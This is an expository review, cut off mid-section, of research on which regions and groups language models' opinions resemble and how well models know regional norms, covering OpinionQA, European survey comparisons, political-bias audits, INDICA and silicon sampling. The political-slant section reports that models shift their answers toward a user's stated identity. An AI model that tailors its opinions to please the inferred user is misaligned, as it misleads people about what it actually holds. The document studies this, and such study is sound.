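Many people share values with a community whose members live all over the country. A Latter-day Saint in Chicago who does not drink is following a church norm that most of her neighbours do not share. An assistant that matched its advice to Chicago would apply her neighbours' norm about drinking instead of her church's.

Religious groups can differ far more than urban and rural people do. TheBlaze's *What Happens When Jews, Christians and the Unreligious Are Asked About Morality* (2016) reports Gallup data from 2001 to 2016 in which 76% of American Jews, 38% of Catholics and 18% of Mormons considered abortion morally acceptable. The figures are old and combine years in which opinion shifted, but a 58-point gap is unlikely to have vanished.

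Opinions also differ by race among people who live in the same kind of place. In Pew's 2018 survey, 60% of white rural residents said that white people do not benefit much from advantages Black people lack, compared with 30% of nonwhite rural residents and 18% of nonwhite urban residents. On this question, nonwhite rural residents were closer to nonwhite urban residents than to white rural residents. An average for rural America would hide this because it mostly reflects the white majority.

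Place also matters less for the politics of some groups. In the Gallup data, the median white Democrat lived 16 miles from a city and the median white Republican 22. Among Black respondents, the median was 7 miles for Democrats and 9 for Republicans.

### Fifteen types of community

The American Communities Project tries to capture more of this variety than an urban-rural split can. Its researchers used 36 measures, including age, race, income and education, to sort more than 3,100 counties into 15 types. These include Big Cities and Exurbs, as well as types that reflect a population or a religion, such as the African American South, Evangelical Hubs and LDS Enclaves, where Latter-day Saints predominate.

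*New Survey Breaks Down America's Complicated Landscape* (Chinni and Pinkus, 2023) reports how many people in each type agreed with a series of statements. The last column of the table shows a largely rural type whose answers were closer to the cities' answers.

| Statement | US | Big Cities | Evangelical Hubs | Rural exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun rights are central to being American | 49% | 30% | 71% | African American South, 40% |
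| Faith and religion are important in American life | 58% | 47% | 70% or more | Graying America, 52% |
| People should be free to express their gender identity | 50% | 61% | 32% | Native American Lands, 60% |

Residents of Native American Lands also gave the strongest support, at 59%, to the claim that children do best with a wage-earning father and a mother at home. As with Utah's views on abortion and discrimination laws, no single scale from liberal to conservative fits both answers. However, the project surveyed people in Native American Lands and Aging Farmlands by telephone and everyone else online. People sometimes agree with a statement more readily when an interviewer reads it to them than when they read it online, which could explain part of this unusual combination. The survey also had only about 340 respondents per type on average, so differences of a few points mean little.

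The types are more useful for predicting opinion than for explaining it. Since the project defines some of them by race or religion, a difference between them could come entirely from who lives there. Opinion in a type can also differ from opinion in the group it is named after. In LDS Enclaves, 53% agreed that abortion should be a decision for a woman and her doctor without government involvement, although few Mormons in the Gallup data found abortion morally acceptable. Many residents are not members of the church, and some people who think abortion is wrong may still want the government to stay out of it.

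The types differ much more on some questions than on others. *Despite National Focus on America's Divisions, One Thing Unites Communities* (Chinni, 2026) reports that agreement that faith matters in American life varied by 34 points across the types in the project's 2025 survey. Agreement that the government should cut social programmes to lower taxes varied by only nine points, and no type exceeded 29%. *America in 2025* (Chinni and Pinkus, 2025) found that majorities in every type wanted more regulation of AI. An assistant could match all 15 types fairly well on questions like the last two without knowing how the types differ.

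### How little a location reveals about one person

Rural people disagree among themselves about as much as they disagree with urban people. In a poll of more than 2,000 rural voters described in *Takeaways* (Swenson, Tribble and Sanders, 2026), about six in ten Republicans said that Trump had improved the national economy, compared with roughly two in ten independents and fewer than one in ten Democrats.

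Living in the city or the country is a weak clue to a person's opinions, much as their state is. In the Fox News poll, living in a rural area instead of an urban one multiplies the odds that someone approves of Trump by about 1.6:

$$\frac{0.45/0.55}{0.34/0.66}\approx 1.6$$

The odds of approval are about 70 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, since 79% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approve. Party predicts approval unusually well here because the question is about a party's leader, but other traits also predict it better than location does. Among white evangelicals, for example, approval is 64%.

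A randomly chosen urban American and a randomly chosen rural American will disagree about Trump 48% of the time. Two rural Americans will disagree slightly more often, about 50% of the time, because rural opinion is more evenly split than urban opinion. Since 55% of rural residents disapprove of Trump, an assistant that assumed a rural user approved of him would be wrong more than half the time.

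## Whose opinions do language models give when no location is mentioned?

When a prompt doesn't describe the user, language models usually give answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and financially comfortable people. On American surveys, how closely a model's answers match people's varies much more by political party than by region. In Europe, a person's country predicts the match at least as well as 15 other traits combined. These results depend heavily on which questions researchers ask and how they let the models answer.

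### OpinionQA

Much of this research uses OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues took from 15 Pew surveys. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The models are long obsolete (the best known, text-davinci-003, dates from 2022), but later studies have kept the questions and the scoring method. A model's alignment score for a group is based on the Wasserstein distance between the model's and the group's opinion distributions, and is 1 if the two match on every question. The score leaves out refusals and treats answers such as "Neither" as the middle of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues calculated it for the whole country and for 60 groups defined by 12 traits, including age, religion, party and region.

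No model closely matched American public opinion. Each of the 60 groups was closer to national opinion than any model was, and most models were about as far from it as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

The models trained only on internet text gave opinions closest to those of people who were moderate, had low incomes and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, well paid, well educated and not religious. This fits OpenAI's report that its raters were mostly young graduates, with almost nobody over 65. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of older people, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. The pattern did not hold for every topic, and even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

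Human feedback also seemed to make the match with Americans worse. For people in the Northeast, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.788 without feedback and text-davinci-003 scored 0.704 with it. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people disagree. In the earlier example of a region that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four answers, a model that always gives the most common answer scores 0.67, lower than the 0.83 for a model that picks all four equally often and so shows no knowledge of the region.

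This probably explains why ada, the smallest of the nine models, had the highest score in every region. A model can score high because it has learned what people think, or only because it spreads its answers out.

### Why the four regions score almost the same

The scores of text-davinci-003 varied least by region among the traits below.

| Trait | Worst-matched group | Best-matched group | Range |
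|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Very conservative, 0.661 | Liberal, 0.721 | 0.060 |
| Party | Republican, 0.679 | Democrat, 0.718 | 0.039 |
| Education | Less than high school, 0.684 | Postgraduate, 0.716 | 0.032 |
| Religion | Orthodox, 0.692 | Agnostic, 0.716 | 0.024 |
| Income | Under $30,000, 0.692 | $100,000 or more, 0.708 | 0.016 |
| Census region | South, 0.695 | Northeast, 0.704 | 0.009 |

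The gap between the parties is about four times the gap between the regions. Some of this reflects real opinion, since party also explained about 15% of the variance in views on abortion, while state explained about 4%. But grouping 50 states into four regions reduces the variation, because averaging states together removes the differences between them. The West, for instance, combines Utah, where support for legal abortion was lowest in PRRI's 2025 survey, with California, Oregon and Washington, the three loosest states in Harrington and Gelfand's index.

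OpinionQA cannot show these differences because the only location it records for respondents is their region. Even if it recorded their state, state figures would be unreliable, because a Pew survey of 5,000 people would include about nine from Wyoming.

The choice of questions also narrows the gap. OpinionQA covers topics from driverless cars to trust in scientists, with 113 questions on news and social media and only four on abortion. An average over all its questions therefore barely reflects the moral questions on which states differ most.

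Similar scores also don't mean that the regions have similar opinions. A model whose answers fall halfway between two states that disagree matches both equally well. In general, for a model's scores *R* in regions A and B,

$$\left|R_A-R_B\right|\le 1-\text{alignment}(A,B)$$

so the difference between a model's scores for two regions is never larger than the difference between the regions themselves, but it can be much smaller. The figure of 0.009 is therefore a minimum. To find out how much the regions really differ, researchers would have to compare them with each other directly.

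Selecting only questions on which two groups' majorities disagree would make a difference between the groups easier to find, but would also exaggerate it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) selected OpinionQA questions this way and warns that the groups may look more different than their full distributions of answers are. For example, two regions that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 on a question have opposite majorities but nearly identical opinions.

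The regional gaps are small, but their direction changed with feedback. All four models trained without feedback matched the South best, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were trained with it, matched the South worst. This would be expected if feedback moved the models towards the views of liberal and educated people, who are less common in the South. It suggests that training can change which region's opinions a model matches best, even when nobody mentions a region during training.

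### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

OpinionQA covers one country and old models. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared newer models with the 50,116 participants in the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One Mistral model counted as two of the ten because they ran it with two levels of reasoning.

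They asked each question 20 times in English and took the model's most common answer. The questions covered personal values, trust, climate change, gender equality and the rights of gay people. For one person and one question, the score is

$$1-\frac{|\text{person's answer}-\text{model's answer}|}{\text{number of answers on the scale}}$$

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 0.6. Wightman and colleagues averaged each person's scores over the questions, so they could relate the average to that person's country and background. OpinionQA compares a model only with groups, so it cannot show how much people within a group differ.

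The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but the same kinds of people tended to score above or below each model's average. The table shows some of these gaps, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups, better matched first | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| People in Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
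| Women and men | 0.010 |

These distances are small but consistent. On a five-point question, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is slightly less than half a step, and the gap by income is about a fifth of a step. People also matched better if they had a higher income, had grown up without money problems, or had more education, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. More religious people matched worse.

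Part of the gap by religion may come from the choice of questions. Several are about homosexuality or equality between men and women, and most models either favoured equal rights or declined to answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest that people with traditional views scored lower for this reason. A survey with more questions about charity or caring for elderly parents might have found a smaller gap.

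### Why people on farms matched best

People who lived on a farm or in the countryside had the highest scores of any type of residence, 0.0145 above the average, even though cities have more graduates and more liberals. People in suburbs also matched the models better than people in big cities did, but there was no steady trend from urban to rural.

The figure combines all 30 countries, and the differences between countries are much larger than 0.0145, so it does not necessarily mean that a Swedish farmer matches the models better than someone in Stockholm. Suppose half of the people on farms lived in countries that score 0.03 above the average, and the other half in average countries. Farm residents would then score 0.015 above the average even if farm and town residents matched the models equally well within every country.

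The sample's composition makes this more likely. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight countries by population, to keep large ones from dominating. Norway, with 1,337 respondents, therefore counts for more than half as much as Germany, with 2,420, despite having far fewer people. Scandinavian countries were among the best matched. If their rural residents are more likely than Bulgaria's to live on scattered farms rather than in villages, the farm category would contain many people from countries that match well anyway.

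The result is still a reason not to assume that models must do worst in the countryside. It also shows why a regional test should compare rural and urban people within the same country or state.

### High scores for answers in the middle

A model can also score well by avoiding the ends of the scale. If people are spread evenly over five answers, a model that always picks the middle one is 1.2 steps from them on average and scores 0.76, while a model that always picks an end is two steps away and scores 0.60. The first model appears much better aligned even though it has not taken a position.

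Some of the ten models favoured the middle. Wightman and colleagues name Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 in their main text, though their appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7. The two models named in the main text had the highest scores overall, but the scores alone are not enough to conclude that they share more of Europe's values than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.58.

Answering in the middle can also create gaps between groups. Someone who often chooses "agree strongly" will be further from a model that does this than someone who chooses "agree", even if they hold the same view. Wightman and colleagues tested whether this explained their main findings by scoring an imaginary model that always gives the middle answer. Some groups matched it better than others, but the pattern differed from that of the real models, so they concluded that middle answers could not explain the findings.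 Middle answers may still matter for individual groups, and a difference as small as the one for farm residents could be partly due to how strongly people word their opinions.

The gaps between groups are more reliable than the overall scores. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times on only 15% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 77%. When Wightman and colleagues drew new samples from the repeated answers, the models' overall scores changed noticeably, but the gaps between groups stayed much the same.

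### Country and background

Countries might score differently only because different kinds of people live in them. To test this, Wightman and colleagues gave extra weight to respondents whose traits were common in the whole sample but rare in their own country. This weighting made the countries resemble one another in education, income, religion and 12 other traits, though some differences in religion remained.

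Accounting for these traits hardly changed the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between countries fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294, and no model's changed by more than 0.0025. Most of the gap must come from other differences between the countries, such as their politics, history or media, or from traits that the survey did not record.

Wightman and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in people's scores they could predict. Country alone explained from 7% of it (for Mistral Large) to 28% (for Claude Opus 4.6), which was about as much as the 15 traits together explained, or more. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%, depending on the model. More than half of the variation was therefore among people from the same country with the same recorded traits.

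Country mattered less when the questions were more abstract. In 21 of them, respondents read a description of an imaginary person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much that person is like them. On these questions, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral's medium-sized model, both in absolute terms and compared with the 15 traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, since country still explained far more than the traits did.

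In the United States, too, average scores for the moral foundations barely differ between counties, while support for legal abortion differs by about 40 points between states. People in two places may value fairness equally and still disagree about whether gay couples should adopt. A model could therefore match every region on a test of abstract values alone, and the test would miss the disagreements that users are likely to bring to the model.

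### Political slant

Other researchers ask whether models lean left or right. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used OpinionQA's method to measure how far the models' answers were from those of Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of all the questions and on 75 to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

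The default answer may depend on whom the model takes the user to be. On 500 of the more partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70 to 77% of the time. This fell to between 14 and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models assume a left-leaning user when the prompt doesn't describe one. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, with no information about the user, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

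This evidence does not settle where the slant comes from. A model that learned left-leaning views in training, and also deferred to users who stated a different identity, would shift far to the right but only slightly to the left. It might also give its default answer when asked what users want to hear. Whatever the source of the slant, leaving the user out of a prompt does not guarantee a neutral test.

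In June 2026 the Washington Post tested which arguments six chatbots gave when answering political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", did so in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

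Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, describes GPT-5.5 as showing a left-leaning bias 80% of the time. A left-leaning answer can agree or disagree with most Americans. GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported. An argument for laws that protect LGBTQ people from discrimination would also count as left-leaning, but it would agree with the majority in every state in PRRI's survey. The share of left-leaning answers therefore cannot show which states a model matches. As The Decoder points out, some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific evidence, so giving both sides equal room is not always more accurate.

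### Moral foundations

Policy questions may miss the moral concerns behind a model's answers. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with statements about each of the five moral foundations. One statement says that loyalty to one's group matters more than individual concerns. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those American liberals and conservatives gave in a 2009 study.

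On average, the models agreed with the statements more strongly than either group did. The table shows how far the models' average rating was above each group's on a six-point scale.

| Foundation | Above liberals | Above conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 |

The models look liberal on Care and Fairness and conservative on Loyalty, Authority and Purity, but a model that agreed with almost anything would give the same result. Liberals rate the first two higher than conservatives do, and conservatives rate the other three higher, so a model that rates everything highly will always be closest to the side with the higher score. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models tend to agree with such statements in general or whether their prompt caused the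 agreement. Testing the models on pairs of contradictory statements would help, since a model that agrees with both is not expressing a moral view.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The human answers were collected 16 years before the study appeared. They came from volunteers, and more than twice as many of them were liberal as conservative. The models were mostly small and are now out of date, and combining their answers may have hidden differences between them. The study is better evidence that questionnaires can mislead than that models have no political leaning.

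### Do multiple-choice answers predict what users see?

Few people ask an assistant to answer multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results apply to conversation. Text-davinci-003 declined to answer only about 2% of the time, although developers use human feedback to discourage models from taking sides on contentious issues. The multiple-choice format may have produced opinions that users would rarely see.

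Wightman and colleagues let the models reply more freely, and 1 to 21% of replies were refusals or invalid answers, depending on the model. To compare all ten models on the same questions, they dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions. Dropping such questions from a regional test could remove the ones on which regions disagree most.

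Small changes in how researchers ask a question can also change the answer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that the wording, the language, the answer format and the way of asking could all change a model's measured political position. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research finding that the answers of models trained without human feedback varied too much with phrasing for a survey to measure their bias. If that is right, the finding that such models matched the South best is doubtful.

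In OpinionQA, shuffling the order of the answers lowered text-davinci-002's score for the Northeast from 0.764 to 0.713. That drop is ten times the model's largest gap between regions. The direction of the regional differences was more stable, since the South remained the best match for davinci and the worst for text-davinci-003.

A question's format may affect who a model takes the user to be. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the question was multiple-choice. A parent who asks for advice in ordinary words gives a different impression. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds that models may tend to agree with any statement they have to rate, so it also collects answers in the models' own words, which are closer to normal use.

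The left lean is unlikely to come from the multiple-choice format alone. The Washington Post looked at arguments instead of chosen options, and all six chatbots it tested still gave one-sided answers on the left more often than on the right. Törnberg and Schimmel also found a left lean, using different questions and mostly different models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that giving a model a political role changed how it classified material in sensitive tasks, which links political positions to practical behaviour. But the researchers assigned those roles, so this doesn't show that a model's default position has the same effect.

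Results from the two formats agree less on how strong the lean is. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the two models furthest to the left in Törnberg and Schimmel's study on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always gave both sides in the Post's test. Google may have changed the model's behaviour between the two versions, but the quiz also accepts only one answer per question, so it could not have shown a model giving both sides.

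## Do language models know what people in a particular region think and do?

Language models get the broad differences between places and groups right but many details wrong, and they tend to portray places as more alike than surveys show. Their accuracy also depends on how researchers ask. Models often predict opinion better when asked for percentages than when asked to answer as a resident.

A language model could report a region's views accurately even if its default answers don't reflect them. For example, a model whose default answers are liberal could still report correctly that most people in Utah do not support legal abortion. It would need that information to describe a local norm or adapt its advice to one.

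### Everyday customs in five regions of India

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of regions with INDICA, a set of 515 questions about daily life in North, South, East, West and Central India. The questions cover subjects such as gifts, food, festivals and traffic, so they are more about what people do than what they think is right. One asks when shops usually offer discounts. People in the North, West and Centre named the festival of Diwali, those in the South named Diwali and Pongal, and those in the East named Durga Puja.

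Five people from each region answered every question. If at least four of them agreed, their answer became the correct one for that region, and otherwise the region had no correct answer to that question. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then did two tasks:

- **Region named.** The question mentions the region, and the model replies in its own words. A reply earns full credit if it describes the same custom without important omissions or additions, and half credit if it contains only the core of the answer or adds too much. There are 1,630 such questions, one for each correct answer.
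- **Region withheld.** The model chooses between the regions' answers without knowing which is which. This shows whose customs it treats as typically Indian. The task uses only the 79 questions on which at least three regions gave different answers.

When the region was named, 13.4 to 20.9% of the replies were fully correct, depending on the model. Most replies were partly correct, and with half credit for those, the models scored between 49.5 and 52.6%. A model would score 50% if every reply were partly correct.

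Madhusudan and colleagues examined 100 partly correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 included too much information, one left something out and ten did both. When asked which colours people in West India avoid, models mentioned mourning, the new moon and particular weekdays, but the correct answer was only black on auspicious holidays. The researchers think the models fill gaps in their regional knowledge with general material about India. But assistants often give long answers even when they know the short one, so the share of fully correct replies probably understates what the models know.

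The best model also depends on which errors matter. Qwen3-VL had the most fully correct replies (20.9%) but also the most wrong ones (17.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest wrong replies (10.6%), though only 14.1% were fully correct. Someone choosing a present for new parents might prefer a long answer that includes the right custom over a short, wrong one.

Models did about equally well on all five regions when the question named the region, but favoured the Centre and the North when it did not.

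| Region | How often models chose its answer |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% |
| North | 22.4–26.1% |
| South | 16.6–19.9% |
| East | 13.3–18.9% |
| West | 12.9–17.7% |

A model with no regional preference would choose each region about 20% of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because Hindi, the main language of the North and Centre, dominates Indian online text and because Hindi films are widely watched. They did not test either explanation.

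The 20% baseline also gives every region equal weight regardless of population. A model that always gave the most common answer in India would favour the more populous regions too, so it would fail this test even if someone had asked it to follow the national majority.

### How much the five regions disagree

Madhusudan and colleagues report that all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of questions, and conclude that everyday knowledge in India is mostly regional. This figure is 52 of the 132 questions that had a correct answer for every region. On the other 383 questions, at least one region had no answer shared by four of its five respondents. Many of the disagreements in India may therefore be among people in the same region, as they are in the United States.

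Five people are also too few to show reliably what a region does. Suppose that in every region 60% of people follow one custom and 40% another. Even though the regions are identical, two regions that each reached agreement would end up with different "correct" answers about a third of the time:

$$\frac{2\times 0.337\times 0.087}{(0.337+0.087)^2}\approx 0.33$$

Here 0.337 is the chance that at least four of five people follow the more common custom, and 0.087 is the chance that at least four follow the other. If the split were 80 to 20, identical regions would seem to disagree only about 2% of the time. Questions on which all five regions reached agreement are more likely to have a lopsided split like this, so chance could explain some of the disagreement but probably not most of it.

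The scoring rule inflates the differences between regions by counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as disagreement about which fabrics are auspicious, although the answers overlap. Other differences are clearly real. For example, the harvest games are bull-taming in the South and kite-flying in the Centre. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so their answers may not reflect the customs of Indians who live in rural areas or don't speak English.

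### Facts about American counties

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. The questions came from official statistics, local news and local Reddit forums. One asks what year researchers began monitoring a particular glacier in Montana.

The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models. Two of them also took the test with web search.

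| Model | Answers in words | Numerical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 3.1% |

The highest scores in the study were 56.8% for answers in words and 15.5% for numerical answers. A numerical answer counts as correct only if it is within 2% of the true figure. If a county's median income is $60,000, an estimate of $61,500 is marked wrong, though it would be accurate enough for most conversations.

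On the questions answered in words, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.3 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 11.4 points. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but they measure it against a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Search more than doubled GPT-4.1's numerical score.

Gao and colleagues blame the design of language models for the poor results with numbers. A simpler explanation is that few texts mention a small county's statistics, so they rarely appear in training data. The improvement in GPT-4.1 fits this explanation, because search can supply a missing figure but doesn't change how the model works.

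These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also provides little evidence of whether models know people's moral views. A model could know a county's median income without knowing that people there disapprove of mowing the lawn on Sunday, or the reverse.

### Flattening

Flattening is a model's tendency to show groups or regions as more alike than they are in surveys. The clearest measurement of it concerns countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which 25,422 people from 90 societies rated how acceptable 150 scenarios were. Each scenario places one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's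 average rating.

The standard deviation between societies was only 43 to 49% as large in the models' estimates as in the real ratings. Within each society, however, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings does not explain the smaller differences between societies.

A model can also rank societies in the wrong order. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour at −1, 0 and 1. Estimates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have half the real spread but the right order, while estimates of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 also have half the spread but reverse the order. Eriksson and colleagues measured the order by the correlation between estimated and real ratings, which averaged only 0.23 to 0.33 over the scenarios.

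The weak ranking turns out to matter more than the flattening. Let *k* be the spread of a model's estimates as a share of the real spread, and *r* their correlation with the real ratings. If the model gets the overall average right, its squared error as a share of the real variance is

$$1+k^2-2rk$$

A model that gave every society the same average rating would have *k* = 0 and an error of 1. With GPT-5's averages, *k* = 0.49 and *r* = 0.27, the error is 0.98, so naming the society would hardly help. Stretching the estimates to the full spread without improving their order would raise the error to 1.46. The error is smallest when *k* equals *r*, so a model that orders societies this poorly should flatten the differences even more. Partial pooling pulls a small county's estimate towards the average for the same reason. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many scenarios,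 but it suggests that developers should not correct flattening by simply exaggerating the differences.

Models ranked societies fairly well on kissing and flirting but poorly on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. If so, models might describe regional disputes over abortion, which get a lot of press coverage, more accurately than regional customs about how long a guest should stay after dinner.

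The language of the prompt explains only part of the shortfall in variation. Asking in a society's own language instead of English removed 22 to 69% of it, but the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

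About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, which makes it a weaker standard for judging GPT-5's estimates. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students and comparing its estimates with students' answers raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Predicting one society's norms accurately is evidently easier than predicting how norms vary. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models estimated everyday norms better than nearly every individual person did, but Eriksson and colleagues note that such evidence comes only from the United States. A model could estimate the average American's views accurately and still fail to predict how views in Ohio differ from those in Vermont.

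It is unknown how much models flatten the regions of one country. The problem could be worse for regions than for countries, because regions usually differ less and people probably write less about their differences. INDICA can't be used to measure this because its answers are customs rather than ratings, so they have no spread to compare.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers test a model's knowledge by having it answer a survey as many different imaginary people, each described by traits such as age, sex and education. They then compare the totals with those from a real survey. This method is called silicon sampling, and its supporters hope it could replace some expensive polls.

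Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the descriptions gave only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Richer descriptions, with up to 20 traits including region, type of residence, income and political orientation, did not consistently improve the results. Predictions of individual answers were close to useless. The models seemed to apply one set of assumptions to each country's name and barely adjust them for the person described.

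Wang also estimated each country's opinion without AI, by averaging the opinions of its neighbours. This was more accurate than every version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well. Likewise, a simulation of Ohio would be of little use if the average of Indiana, Michigan and Pennsylvania predicted Ohioans' views better.

When Wang gave the model an answer scale with only numbers, it often ranked the countries backwards on questions where a higher number means less of something. Labelling the ends of the scale in words fixed this. In a test of regional knowledge, a model that misreads an unlabelled scale could therefore appear not to know a region when it does. Both of Wang's models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) are small and old by current standards, so larger models may make better use of the descriptions.

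Within a single country, accuracy depends heavily on the question. Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared simulated Chileans' answers with a real survey and found over 90% accuracy on questions about trust but uneven accuracy on other questions. The simulation was most accurate for people aged 45 to 59.

A simulation can also get one overall result right while getting the pattern of opinions behind it wrong. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared eight models with 843 Americans who had taken part in an experiment about affordable housing. It measured how support changed when a proposed development moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile, and how much this change differed between homeowners and renters. The difference was −0.285 among people and −0.242 in Qwen 2.5 14B, the only model close enough to meet the study's standard. But Qwen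 still misrepresented how opinions varied within and between groups. Similarly, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports that models that came closer to a group's answers to each question still missed how those answers were related, such as whether people who support one policy tend to oppose another.

### Ninety-eight groups in Singapore

Communities relevant to a regional test may share a religion or ethnicity instead of a territory. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, studied 98 groups of Singaporeans defined by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by a pair of these, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 55 to 64. They told models to answer 214 questions from the World Values Survey as a typical member of each group. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the group's most common answer, so the scores don't reflect disagreement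 within a group.

GPT-4.1 was correct 57.4% of the time on 48 of the groups. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) seven small open models on the answers of the other 50 groups. The models' average accuracy on the 48 groups left out of the training rose by 17.4 points. One model, Sailor2-8B, rose from 35.6% to 72.0%.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine traits, such as inferring what Chinese Buddhists think from separate data on Chinese people and on Buddhists. But the models had seen the test questions in training, and only the groups were new. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer, and on many others most groups agreed. A model could therefore have improved a good deal by memorizing the usual Singaporean answer to each question. Testing the models on new questions, or comparing them with one that always gives that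 answer, would show how much they had learned about the groups.

Before fine-tuning, the models did better on young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans than on older people, Malays and Indians. Fine-tuning narrowed the gaps between groups in the share of correct answers but widened the gaps in the size of the errors, relative to the group the models did worst on. The table shows average errors for two groups, as a share of the answer scale.

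| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malays aged 55–64 | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Chinese aged 25–34 | 0.239 | 0.145 |
| Gap | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| Gap as a share of the larger error | 24% | 33% |

Errors fell for both older Malays and young Chinese people after the training, and the absolute gap between them narrowed slightly. The widening that Tan and colleagues report appears only when the gap is measured relative to the remaining error. It is therefore compatible with better service for everyone, although older Malays still had larger errors than young Chinese people after the training.

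### Asking for percentages

Researchers can ask a model what share of a group would choose each answer, instead of having it play individual respondents. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods on 84 political questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20 times as a member of the group, and separately asked it to predict the percentages.

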